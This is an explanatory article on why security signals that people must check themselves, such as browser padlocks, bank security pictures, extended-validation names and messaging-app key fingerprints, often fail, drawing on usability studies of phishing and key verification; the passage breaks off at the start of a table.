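# Why verification signals that humans must actively check tend to fail

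## What does a verification signal ask of the person who sees it?

A verification signal is anything on display that lets a person check whether something is genuine, correct or safe. Examples include the padlock in a browser's address bar, the string of digits that two users of a messaging app can compare, the full-page warning about a website's certificate, the label on an AI-generated picture and the numbered citation in a chatbot's answer. In each case, software does part of the checking and leaves the rest to the person looking at the screen, who may be busy, tired or unaware that anything remains to be done. Researchers in computer security, and in the older field that studies warnings on products and in workplaces, have spent decades studying how people handle the part left to them.

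In the 2000s, for example, Bank of America, ING Direct and several other companies had each online banking customer choose a picture. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) describes how the system worked. The customer typed a username on one page and, on an unfamiliar computer, might also have to answer a challenge question. A second page then showed the chosen picture above the password box. The banks told customers to look for the picture before typing their password. A criminal who had only copied the bank's page would not know which picture to show.

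Suppose a customer whose picture is a tiger follows a link in an email and lands on such a copy. In place of the tiger is a message that the bank is upgrading its picture service. She has to notice that the tiger is missing from a page that otherwise looks the same as always. She has to understand that a missing picture can mean a forged page, and believe that it does today, despite the more ordinary explanation in the message. She has to care enough to interrupt paying a bill. She has to know what to do instead, such as typing the bank's address herself or telephoning, and then do it, without calling a number that the forger has printed on the page. If she fails at any of these steps, the picture doesn't protect her. Schechter and colleagues made this point before testing real bank customers on this task.

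### Cranor's framework

The standard account of this chain is Lorrie Faith Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008). The "human in the loop" is the person a system relies on for some step that its security needs. Cranor started from the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which comes from warnings research. Mayhorn and Wogalter describe its stages in *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010). A source sends a warning through some channel to a receiver. Unless something blocks the process, the receiver goes through attention, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation, and may then act.

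Cranor added two components that computing seemed to need. One is capability, because security systems sometimes require people to do things they cannot do. The other is interference, because an attacker may tamper with the signal. She cites a demonstration in which malicious web servers made browsers display the lock icon without a secure connection. The table lists the main steps for the receiver, the question for each, and an example of how it can fail.

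| Step | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention switch | Does the person notice the signal? | A small icon sits at the edge of the window while the person reads the middle. |
| Attention maintenance | Do they attend long enough to take it in? | They close a dialog box after its first few words. |
| Comprehension | Do they understand what it means? | An eyeball icon stands for blocked cookies, and hardly anyone guesses so. |
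| Knowledge acquisition | Do they know what to do about it? | The warning names a danger and offers no way out. |
| Attitudes and beliefs | Do they think it accurate and worth their attention? | The same warning was wrong last week. |
| Motivation | Do they want to act, and to act carefully? | Acting would delay the task they came for. |
| Capability | Are they able to act? | A password policy requires them to memorize random-looking strings. |
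| Behavior | Does the action succeed? | They press the wrong button, or cannot tell whether it worked. |

Two further steps, retention and transfer, matter mostly for training. The person must remember a lesson and recognize when it applies. Cranor notes that a warning that appears automatically at the moment of danger may make transfer unnecessary. The bank's picture gives no such warning, so its user has to recall an old instruction when nothing on the page prompts her to.

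Cranor offered the framework as a checklist. She left the relations between its parts "intentionally vague", noted that people skip or repeat steps, and said that its usefulness to engineers still needed validation. Others have still adopted it. *How to design browser security and privacy alerts* (2018), a review of design guidelines, prefers it to general models of communication as more comprehensive. Cranor would have designers ask whether software could do the job without the person before they ask any of the questions in the table.

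Suppose 1,000 customers land on a forged bank page that lacks the usual security picture. Half of them notice that the picture is missing (500), half of those understand what that means (250), and 80% of those act on it (200). The picture has protected only 20% of the customers, even though at least half of the people who reached each step completed it.

Fixing one step helps less than one might hope. If everyone who understood the signal acted on it, the total would rise from 200 to 250. If everyone noticed that the picture was missing, and nothing else changed, it would rise to 400. A longer chain loses more people. Even when each of six steps succeeds 90% of the time, only 53% of the people who start are protected. These figures are rough, because a customer who understands nothing and closes the page out of irritation is just as safe as one who reasoned it out.

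### What the padlock and the fingerprint stand for

Comprehension is a taller order than it may appear, because the best-known security signals stand for rather narrow technical facts.

Browsers and websites use HTTPS to encrypt the traffic between them. That traffic crosses many machines that belong to neither side, perhaps including the wireless router in a café. Under the older HTTP, whoever controls one of those machines can read or alter the traffic. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), from Google's Chrome browser team, explains that this person can even divert the browser to content of their choosing. HTTPS prevents this. In the 1990s it was a special precaution for banks and shops. By 2015 it covered roughly 30–45% of the pages people loaded in Chrome, and by about 2020 it covered 95–99%.

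To set up such a connection, the two sides use pairs of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner of a pair shares the public key freely and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, therefore compares the public key to a lock. The owner can also sign things with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. But the mathematics doesn't provide a way to know whose public key one has. If an impostor passes off a key as a friend's, the sender will encrypt everything to the impostor, who can read it, encrypt it again with the friend's real key and send it on without either friend noticing.

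For websites, the certificate deals with this problem without involving the visitor. A certificate is a signed digital statement that ties a public key to a domain name such as example.com. An organization called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes how one such authority does this without human involvement. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept, and they check the signature automatically. The browser's maker decides which certificates to accept. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will show a full-page warning after March 15, 2027, for sites whose certificates depend on one type of authority key.

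Josh Aas, writing as executive director of the organization behind Let's Encrypt, explained in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (2015) that a basic certificate establishes only that a key belongs to a domain. It carries no information about the site's content, its reputation or the people who run it, though Aas observed that many people think it should. A thief who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can therefore get a valid certificate for it, and a visitor's connection to the thief will be private and tamper-proof.

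Two people on a messaging app who want to be sure they have each other's real keys must check them themselves. A thousand-digit number is too long to read aloud, so the software computes a key fingerprint, a short string that identifies the key and, according to EFF's *Fingerprint*, is usually around 40 letters and numbers long. The two people read their fingerprints to each other, or one scans a square code on the other's screen with a phone. Security researchers call these steps an authentication ceremony. The comparison should take place face to face or over a channel other than the app. EFF's *Key Verification* explains that asking a personal question in the chat ("what was I wearing when we last met?") is no substitute, because an impostor in the middle can put the same question to the real friend and relay the answer. A friend's key may change when they change phones, and the two people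 should then compare again.

### Passive and active, present and absent

Signals also differ in how much they depend on a person noticing them. A passive indicator, such as a padlock, a label or a citation number, appears on the screen without interrupting. An active warning stops the task until the person responds. Cranor places these at the two ends of a scale, with sounds and animations in between.

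Chrome recently moved one of its signals along that scale. For years it marked pages without HTTPS as "Not Secure" in the address bar. Since October 2026 it has by default stopped before making an insecure connection to a public site and required the user's permission to continue. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, give three reasons for the change. People can overlook a badge. Some insecure connections, such as a redirect that is over in an instant, never produce a page that could show one. And the badge appears only after the exposure has happened. They consider this third reason the most critical, and it applies even to a user who always checks the badge.

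Interrupting users gets their attention but doesn't help them with the later steps, and each interruption burdens them. Chrome's designers therefore chose not to repeat the warning for an insecure site that the user visits regularly. Thompson and colleagues explain that the designers also exempted addresses on private networks, where fewer attackers can reach the traffic. Cranor similarly recommends keeping active warnings for severe hazards that the user can do something about, and using quieter signals for frequent, minor ones.

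A danger signal appears when something is wrong, but the padlock and the bank's picture are safety signals, which appear when all is well. A customer on a forged page therefore has to react to the signal's absence. The security researcher Peter Gutmann, in a mailing-list post titled *So please tell me. Why is my solution wrong?*, calls this the "Simon Says problem", after the children's game in which players must obey an order only if it begins with those two words. People are bad at this game. Gutmann adds that an attacker can defeat most such pictures by leaving them out, or by showing a broken-image icon or a notice about an upgrade.

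*The absence of indicators*, a design guideline from the German university Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, concludes that designers should not expect users to notice a missing indicator and should mark bad sites instead. This advice is sound as far as it goes, but software must recognize bad sites to mark them, whereas a bank can show a customer her tiger without knowing anything about forgeries. A warning system therefore has to be judged by how good its warnings are.

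### How often a check is right

Suppose a browser filter examines 1,000 pages, 10 of which are forged. The base rate is the share of all cases in which something is wrong, here 1%. The detection rate is the share of those bad cases that the filter catches, so if it flags 9 of the 10 forgeries, its detection rate is 90%. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, so if the filter also flags 20 genuine pages, it raises 20 false alarms. Each figure means little without the others. A filter that flagged every page would have a detection rate of 100% but be useless. When attacks are rare, even a good filter can raise more false alarms than true ones.

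People have detection rates too. In the bank example, the rate is 20%, the share of forged logins that customers caught with the help of the picture.

False alarms can be harder to define than the arithmetic suggests. According to EFF's *Key Concepts in Encryption*, certificate errors most often arise because a hotel or café network is trying to redirect the user to its own login page, or because of a bureaucratic mistake in the certificate system. Occasionally the cause is a thief or a spy agency. The warning on the hotel network is correct, because somebody is interfering with the connection, but the user is in no danger. The user also has almost no way to tell this harmless interference from an attack.

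Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal they see repeatedly. Cranor distinguishes it from the distrust that false alarms cause. After three false warnings, someone may read the fourth and decide not to believe it. Habituation can make people barely take in a warning even if every earlier one was correct. Cranor also cautions that frequent interruptions about minor hazards may lead people to ignore similar warnings about severe ones.

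## Why did browser padlocks fail to protect people?

Browsers have shown a lock on HTTPS pages since the early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, according to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The lock was only useful to people who looked for it, knew what it meant and stopped when it was missing. Researchers did little to count these people until the mid-2000s, when phishing, in which criminals lure people to forged pages and collect the passwords they type there, was spreading fast.

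### Looking for forgeries and missing them

*Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) describes a study in which 22 university students and staff tried to tell real websites from fakes. Each participant saw 19 sites in random order, 7 genuine and 12 forged. Nine of the forgeries were phishing sites the researchers had collected in the summer of 2005, and the other three were sites they had built themselves using more advanced tricks. The participants knew that some sites were fakes and that their only task was to find them, so they had an easier time than someone visiting a site to pay a bill.

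On average, participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly and got about 40% wrong. Someone who called every site fake would have got 12 right.

Five of the 22 participants (23%) judged sites only by the page's content, such as its logos, its layout and whether its links worked, and never looked at the address bar or any other part of the browser. They had the five lowest scores (6, 7, 7, 9 and 9) and were wrong 60% of the time. The 40% error rate in the paper's abstract is the average for all participants, although the abstract reads as if it were for these five. Another eight people looked at the address but not at any sign of HTTPS, and two more looked for the letters "https" but not the lock. The remaining seven noticed or looked for the padlock.

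Noticing a padlock didn't reliably tell participants whether a site was genuine, either. The browser displays its padlock in its own frame, outside the page, but anyone can put a picture of a padlock inside a page. Some participants trusted those pictures more than the real padlock. One forged PayPal site imitated the browser's frame, with a false address bar and false signs of HTTPS, and fooled 81% of participants. The most successful forgery was a copy of the Bank of the West's homepage at "bankofthevvest.com", with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants, including a customer of the bank who had expert knowledge of security and used every signal the browser offered. Meanwhile, 77% of participants rejected a genuine E*Trade page with an HTTPS connection. It was a plain page for mobile phones, hosted at an address they didn't recognize.

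These percentages are rough because there were only 22 participants. Still, many of them judged whether a site was genuine by how professional it looked, which a forger can copy perfectly.

### Bank customers who were not looking

Schechter and colleagues tested what people do when nobody has told them to look for fakes. They asked 67 customers of one bank to complete five small banking tasks, such as finding the date of their last statement. Each participant worked alone on a laptop in a Harvard classroom. One group of 28 used their own accounts, while the other 39 used test accounts and played the role of a doctor. The researchers also told 20 of the role-players that the doctor wanted to keep his password secure.

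The first login was normal, but software on the laptop tampered with the next three. At the second login, it removed the lock and the letters "https". At the third, it also replaced the customer's chosen security picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature (the notice misspelled "maintenance"). At the fourth, a full-page Internet Explorer 7 warning replaced the password page and recommended against continuing.

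| What the researchers changed | Logged in, own account | Logged in, playing a role | Logged in, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the signs of HTTPS | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 | 63 of 63 (100%) |
| Also removed the chosen picture | 23 of 25 (92%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| Replaced the password page with a warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 22 of 35 (63%) | 30 of 57 (53%) |

The totals shrink because the researchers left out anyone whose behavior they couldn't confirm. This slightly affects the last row, where the three people they left out were all using their own accounts. These three said they had entered a password, but the software recorded none. If they didn't enter one, the 36% becomes 32%.

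Nobody mentioned the missing lock when asked whether the first tampered login had given them any difficulty. At least three people knew about the signs of HTTPS, though, because they mentioned them in a questionnaire afterwards when explaining their reaction to something else.

Schechter and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the three signals, because every participant encountered the changes in the same order. By the time the warning page appeared, participants had already been through two odd logins and may have become suspicious. Few of them had seen such a page before, and people who see warnings often may take them less seriously.

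People who used their own accounts were more careful than the role-players. The difference was statistically significant for the role-players as a whole and for those who had read about the doctor's concern for his password, but not for the other role-players alone. Reading that extra paragraph about security didn't help. Of the 17 role-players who read it, 12 went past the warning, compared with 10 of the 18 who didn't, and that gap may be due to chance. Many security experiments use role-playing to spare people real risks, and their figures may therefore make people look more careless than they are.

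The banks' advice may have done some harm. Bank of America told customers that if they recognized their picture, they would "know for sure" that the site was genuine. But an attacker positioned between the customer and the bank can fetch the picture from the bank and display it. One participant said he ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the correct picture.

### Did the laboratory make people careless?

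Andrew Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, liked this experiment but thought it exaggerated how often people ignore such signals in real life. He suspected that the most cautious customers had left before it began. Three people refused to sign the consent form because they worried about their banking data. Five more said they couldn't remember their login details, which may have been a polite way of refusing.

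Patrick also objected that participants in experiments guess what the researchers want and try to provide it. They concentrate on the task, and this one required logging in, so refusing would have felt like failing a test. They obey people who seem to be in charge, and they accept a large risk more readily when it grows in small steps, as it did here.

The missing customers can't have mattered much. If all eight had taken part with their own accounts and refused to log in without their picture, 23 of 33 people, or 70%, would still have typed their passwords. One reader who replied to Patrick, a colleague of Dhamija's who had reviewed the paper, added that people who guard their privacy don't necessarily watch for security signals, and that people do forget passwords.

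The pressure to finish the task is harder to dismiss. Patrick suggested recruiting members of the general public and making the login part of a larger task, such as drawing up an investment plan. In 2013 Lee and Bauer partly followed this suggestion in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*. They used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to recruit people to try out a new bank's website from wherever they normally used a computer. The participants thought they were testing its deposit feature. Most of them logged in five times over at least five days to report deposits, which they received as their pay. Each time, a message told them not to enter their password if they didn't recognize their security picture. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture.

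Of the 482 people who finished, 352 (73%) entered their password anyway. In the version most like a real bank's site, 30 of 40 (75%) did. This is lower than the 92% (23 of 25) in the classroom, as Patrick would have predicted, but both samples are small and chance could explain the gap. The fictitious bank also introduced its own bias, since a few participants wrote that they had logged in only for the study. However, the rate barely changed when Lee and Bauer doubled the pay or warned people that a compromised account would cost them their earnings.

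So Patrick may well have been right that 92% is too high, but most people still failed the test outside a classroom and with no experimenter present. That leaves open whether a picture that stops a quarter of customers is worth having. Another of Patrick's readers pointed out that the pictures cost banks little, so even an 8% cut in phishing losses could be worth the money.

Lee and Bauer also tried to improve the picture. Making it nine times as large didn't help (87% logged in when it was missing), and neither did requiring people to click on it first (74%). A blinking picture did better, at 57%. This was the only statistically significant result among eleven comparisons, and only by a small margin, so it may be luck.

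Asking people whether they check cannot replace testing them. In the version most like a real bank's, only 3 of 40 participants agreed that they had not looked at the picture before typing their password. Some of the others may have looked, seen the maintenance notice and believed it. If so, they failed because they believed the notice, and a more eye-catching picture would not have protected them.

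People can do better when they expect an attack and have a reason to catch it. Lee and Bauer describe an earlier study by Herzberg and Margulies in which about 60% of users detected forged login pages that lacked their picture. Those users were taking computer science courses, knew attacks were coming and could earn bonus points for spotting them. The researchers also excluded the 26% who made no effort to take part.

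Lee and Bauer gathered some evidence about padlocks by accident. They had trouble getting a certificate for the fictitious bank, so its site never showed any sign of HTTPS. All 482 people used the site to the end, and the paper mentions one who asked about the missing "https".

### What people thought the padlock meant

Someone who notices the padlock can still misread it. In 2022, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, who all worked at Google, reported a survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States in *It builds trust with the customers*. They showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and asked how trustworthy it seemed. One group saw the usual padlock in the address bar, another saw a "tune" icon, which usually stands for settings, and a third saw no icon.

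When the padlock was present, 44% of people mentioned it in explaining their judgment, while 23% to 26% mentioned its absence when it was missing. Most people wrote about the shop's look, structure or content, much as Dhamija's participants had. These figures would probably be lower in ordinary browsing, because the survey asked people to think about trust and security.

At the end, everyone saw the padlock and ticked what they thought it meant. Only 11% ticked a secure connection and nothing else. The researchers describe the other 89% as having misconceptions, but this figure combines two different groups. Of the whole sample, 59% knew that the padlock referred to the connection but believed it also promised other things, such as a secure website. The other 30% did not associate it with the connection at all.

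A list of tempting answers may also have inflated the error. In 2016 Felt, Reeder and colleagues, in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, asked 733 people to explain in their own words what Chrome's green lock meant. About 40% mentioned the connection, and only about 3% said the lock meant the site was trustworthy. Another 36% mentioned security in general terms, so it is unclear what they thought the lock meant. The respondents also probably knew more than most people, because they had volunteered to install a Chrome extension to give feedback, many after reading about it on technology sites. Of all those who answered the surveys, 90% were men.

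The misreading affected people's judgment of the shop. Among those who had mentioned the padlock, 88% of the people who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2019), in which more people clicked on phishing links or gave their passwords to phishing sites when signs of HTTPS were displayed.

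Google tried to make the signals clearer before it gave up on the lock. Felt and colleagues found that only 21% of respondents thought Chrome's icon for unencrypted pages, a small white sheet of paper, meant something not secure, and 9% took it for the website's own logo. Chrome also used a green lock for a good connection and a red lock with a slash for a broken one, colors that many colorblind people can't tell apart. The researchers tested forty icons and chose three: a green lock for HTTPS, a black circle with an exclamation point for HTTP and a red triangle for a failed certificate check. Chrome adopted them in 2016. The new shapes were easier to tell apart, but in the Chrome team's survey of 1,880 people five years later, only 11% gave the exact meaning of the lock.

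### Why forged pages have padlocks too

It was once reasonable to treat a padlock as a sign of an honest site. Felt and colleagues explain that a valid certificate used to be too hard for a typical phisher to get. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. Certificates then became cheap and easy to get for anyone, including phishers. By 2023, according to the Chromium Blog, nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and therefore showed the padlock.

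A padlock helps visitors tell genuine sites from forged ones only if it appears more often on one kind than the other. Suppose that 50% of genuine login pages show a padlock and only 5% of forged ones do. Seeing a padlock then cuts the odds that a page is forged to a tenth of what they were. If 95% of both kinds show one, the padlock does not change the odds. The padlock still meant that the connection was encrypted, but it no longer helped people identify honest sites. In 2019 the FBI advised the public not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon, as iTnews Asia reported in *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

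### A company's name in the address bar

Browsers also had a signal meant to show who ran a site. Before issuing an extended-validation certificate, a certificate authority spends days or weeks checking which legal entity controls the domain, and it charges more for this. Most browsers displayed the company's name and country beside the address. The checks were meant to prevent a phisher from getting such a certificate in PayPal's name.

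In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested this signal on people during their everyday browsing. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users, leaving only a padlock, while another 1% saw the name as usual. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. Patrick's main objections don't apply here, because these people were using their own accounts and had no experimenter to please.

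Thompson and colleagues found no sign that people held back when they no longer saw the company name, as some should have if they treated it as a condition for trusting a site. Users submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 page visits with or without the name. They accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it. They also stayed on pages about as long and left them about as often. When the researchers looked at 20 popular sites separately, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits, and they couldn't rule out that ordinary differences in browsing caused it.

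People opened the panel behind the name on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% when only the padlock was there, but they rarely used anything inside. Either the name made them curious or its larger size led to more accidental clicks.

This experiment simulated a forgery that was perfect except for the missing name. A missing name might still help someone at an obviously wrong address, but the researchers say they did not test this. They also couldn't see whether people became cautious in ways Chrome doesn't measure, such as typing a throwaway password.

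Even people who read the company name could be misled by it. The personal finance site mint.com displayed "Intuit Inc.", the name of its owner. One security researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the payments firm and got an extended-validation certificate for it. Thompson and colleagues showed groups of Americans a PayPal login page with various country codes beside the company name, three of them wrong. No more than 8% of any group remarked on anything odd about the code. Troy Hunt recalls in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that by August 2019 the makers of both Chrome and Firefox had announced they were dropping the display.

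### Taking the lock away

Chrome removed the padlock in stages. Slides by Thompson and colleagues show that Chrome 67 displayed a lock with the word "Secure", Chrome 69 dropped the word, and the eventual plan was to show nothing. The slides also compare a "check engine" light with an "engine OK" light. Cars have only the "check engine" light, and drivers don't seem to miss the other.

In September 2023, Chrome 117 replaced the lock with the tune icon on desktop computers and Android phones. Google planned to remove the lock entirely on iPhones, where tapping it did nothing. Chromium Blog gives several reasons. HTTPS had become the norm, so the lock no longer marked anything special. People took it as a sign of trustworthiness, which helped phishers. Many also never realized that they could click it to reach a site's permissions and other settings, and the tune icon looks more clickable. The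 lock remained inside the panel that opens when users click the icon, next to a statement about the connection.

The survey of 1,880 people had suggested that replacing the padlock with the tune icon might cause some alarm. When they saw the padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 53% when they saw the tune icon and 50% when they saw nothing. But when Chrome tried the tune icon on real users, they opened the panel behind it more often and expressed no confusion. In the survey, people put off by the missing padlock became far more willing to buy after reading in the panel that the connection was secure, but the panel would have shown the same words for a fraudulent shop with a valid certificate.

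Chrome kept marking unencrypted pages as insecure after it removed the lock icon, but those warnings don't protect visitors from a forged page with a valid certificate. If the browser doesn't recognize the forgery, the visitor's main clue is the address.

Thompson and colleagues also tested how well people read addresses. They showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at "accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com" and asked them to identify the website. The end of that address, tinyurl.com, shows who controls it. Only 13% of participants identified the site by its address, while 85% said it was Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, most of them designed to make the real domain stand out, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in.

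## Why does hardly anyone verify encryption keys?

Browsers check websites' keys automatically, but people who encrypt messages to each other must check each other's keys themselves. Early encryption software also left them to create, publish and collect the keys.

### Two tests of encrypted email

PGP is a program for encrypting and signing email. By the late 1990s its fifth version had icons, buttons and menus, and its makers advertised it as suitable for novices. Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested it in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* because its interface was good by ordinary standards, which they suspected weren't enough for security.

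"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" defines security software as usable if the people expected to use it reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform, can figure out how to perform them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the software to keep using it.

Whitten and Tygar also described five properties that make security hard to design for. The first, the unmotivated user property, is that people sit down to send email or browse the web, and security is only a secondary goal. They therefore easily put off learning about it or assume that it is working. The abstraction property is that security depends on abstract rules, which are routine for programmers but which other people may find alien. The lack of feedback property is that software can't easily show users whether their settings are right, since only the users know what they want. The barn door property is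 that once someone leaves a secret unprotected, even briefly, an attacker may already have read it. The weakest link property is that a single mistake can be enough for an attacker, so users can't safely learn by trial and error as they might with a word processor.

For the test, 12 experienced email users each played the coordinator of a political campaign. None could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography beforehand. They had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five team members in signed and encrypted email. To do this, they had to create a key pair, publish the public key, fetch the team members' public keys and encrypt the message with those keys. The participants had manuals, and the researchers answered their emails as the team members.

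Four of the 12 succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted. Two of them noticed at once, but the third seemed to think the software had encrypted it for him. Of the 11 who worked out how to encrypt anything, seven used only their own public keys, so the team members couldn't read their messages.

Eight participants fetched the team members' keys from a key server, a public database where anyone can publish a key under a name. Only three wondered aloud whether to trust the keys. One noticed that the campaign manager had signed all of them and took this as evidence that they were genuine. The other two raised the question in the last ten minutes and got no further. PGP displayed ratings of each key's validity and trustworthiness, but none of the three used them. Whitten and Tygar expected most real users to accept every key they got, because such users worry about eavesdroppers, not forged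 keys. They suggested hiding the ratings from beginners.

Sixteen years later, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar test of Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP encryption to webmail. Ten pairs of students tried to use it to send each other tax information. One pair succeeded, after 45 minutes, and one of its members had already learned about public-key cryptography. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Seven pairs, including the successful one, at some point encrypted a message with the sender's own public key. Another student emailed his friend his private key and the password that protected it.

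The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel replied to Whitten and Tygar that PGP's model of key certification was more to blame than its screens. PGP expected people to collect a key for everyone they wrote to and to judge from other people's signatures whether each key was genuine. They would have had to do this even with better icons. The Mailvelope test gives his view some support, though the samples were small. Mailvelope's screens were new, but most pairs made the same mistake as most of the people who had managed to encrypt in 1999.

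### What messaging apps left to the user

Modern messaging apps removed most of this work. Signal, for example, creates the user's keys automatically, and a central server gives each user's public key to anyone who wants to message them. In April 2016, WhatsApp gave more than a billion people encryption based on Signal's protocol, and they didn't have to do anything.

Two friends using an encrypted messaging app have to trust its server to give them each other's keys. If someone breaks into the server, or a court forces its operator to cooperate, the server can hand out an impostor's key instead. When this happens at the start of a conversation, the friends can discover it only by comparing key fingerprints. They may not know that they should, may not find where the app displays the fingerprints, or may compare them badly.

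In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016) simulated such an attack on 28 computer science students in Vienna. Each student used Signal to chat with "Bob", a researcher in another room. Partway through, the researchers replaced Bob's key with an attacker's. The students' messages stopped going through, and all 28 opened the error notice, which led to a dialog about Bob's new key. Four accepted the key without reading the text. In the written instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob's identity and mentioned that they could call him into the room.

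Seven of the 28 participants compared keys with Bob. Eight never reached the page that displayed the keys. That page showed two long strings with no instructions, and one student asked, "ok, those are keys, but what am I gonna do with them?"

Another 13 students believed that they had verified Bob when they hadn't. Six of them thought that accepting the new key had verified him. Four had met him or asked him questions. One took the keys shown on the page as proof, and another asked Bob whether he thought the chat was secure. This is arguably worse than not checking, because these students would probably have kept using a connection that an attacker could read, now convinced that it was safe.

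Even comparing the keys properly didn't always help. All seven students who did so learned that the keys didn't match, but Signal didn't explain what this meant or what to do next. Only three suspected some kind of attack, while three others thought the app was malfunctioning.

### What instruction and design can do

These students knew they were supposed to verify something but not that verifying meant comparing keys. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested how much it helps to tell people what verifying involves. They recruited 36 pairs of friends, mostly students, and put the two friends in separate rooms. Each pair had to send a credit card number using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn. The researchers told everyone to make sure that they were really talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. They also said the app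 should have ways to help.

Twelve pairs received only these instructions. The other 24 first read six short slides, which explained that a hacker could intercept their messages and that they needed to make sure they saw the same key as their friend. The slides didn't say where to find the key or how to compare it.

Without the slides, the pairs completed the authentication ceremony in 14% of attempts, and only two of the 12 pairs completed it at all. With the slides, the rate was 79%. Vaziripour and colleagues mention a similar result by Herzberg and Leibowitz, who gave 39 people some instruction about encryption. Most of them failed at first, but about three-quarters succeeded after further instruction about authentication.

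The pairs who didn't see the slides still tried to confirm who they were talking to. They recognized each other's voices or faces and asked questions that only their friend could answer. These methods can expose a stranger pretending to be a friend, but not an attacker in the middle who relays the real friend's replies. When asked who else might be able to read their messages, participants in both groups named app developers, people with access to the phone, hackers and governments. Nobody explicitly described an attacker between the two phones, the main danger the ceremony is meant to detect.

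The 79% overstates how many attempts were secure. Vaziripour and colleagues counted any comparison of keys as a success, and many pairs messaged each other the key in the same app. An attacker who controls the connection could alter that message too. At most 44 of the 72 attempts (61%) used a method that the researchers classed as secure, such as scanning the code in person. Pairs who failed with their first app also got a hint before they tried the next one.

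App design also mattered. Among pairs who had seen the slides, 96% succeeded with Viber, 79% with WhatsApp and 63% with Messenger. Viber displayed the key only during a call that users started from within the ceremony, so those who got that far had little chance to make a mistake. However, the call began with a button labeled "Trust this contact", which many people hesitated to press before they had checked anything. One participant accidentally marked his partner as trusted and found no way to undo it. WhatsApp briefly showed a green checkmark when two codes matched, which left some people unsure whether they had finished.

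Pairs who succeeded took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the ceremony and another 7.8 minutes to complete it, a total of 11 minutes for a single contact, even though they already knew they were looking for a key.

Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, tried to get the same benefit without slides. They modified Signal to prompt users to perform the ceremony and made the ceremony simpler. They tested the new version with 30 pairs, who received no training and only a small bonus for behaving securely. Most users found and completed the ceremony, and did so faster than with the original Signal, but many were still unsure what it was for.

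That confusion does no harm as long as the keys match, because a person who follows the steps correctly gets the protection whether or not they understand it. But if the keys don't match, the user has to recognize a possible attack and stop using the connection. In the Vienna experiment, four of the seven students who found a mismatch didn't recognize it as a possible attack.

### Fingerprints that almost match

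Someone who knows about the ceremony and finds it still has to compare two meaningless strings. In the 2017 study, Vaziripour and colleagues saw participants read out half the key and call that "good enough", while some listeners stopped paying attention after the first few digits matched. In several pairs, one person read the whole key aloud and the other just agreed. An impostor could agree just as easily, because the listener never shows any knowledge of the key.

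Nobody can choose a key's fingerprint directly, but an attacker can exploit these shortcuts by generating huge numbers of keys and keeping the one whose fingerprint looks most like the friend's. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, worked out how hard this would be for a 112-bit fingerprint, which has 28 characters in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f).

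Matching a fingerprint exactly would take around 2¹¹² tries, which is out of reach. An attacker could instead match only the first and last 24 bits (six characters at each end), where people tend to look, and at least half of the 64 bits in the middle. The middle requirement adds little work, since two random strings of bits agree in about half their places anyway. The two ends together have 48 bits, so a suitable fingerprint turns up about once in 2⁴⁹ tries. Dechand and colleagues put the chance of finding one within that many tries at 66%. They recommend that apps make each fingerprint slow to compute. By the estimates they cite, 2⁴⁹ tries would then cost roughly a billion dollars, and far less without the slowdown.

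Researchers recruited 1,047 people through Mechanical Turk to find out whether they would notice when two strings didn't quite match. Each participant saw a business card and a phone, each displaying a string, and had to click "Match" or "Doesn't Match". Of the 40 comparisons that counted, four contained a near match made by an imaginary attacker. Each participant tried four of the six formats tested.

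| Format | Part of an example | Forgeries missed | Genuine matches rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
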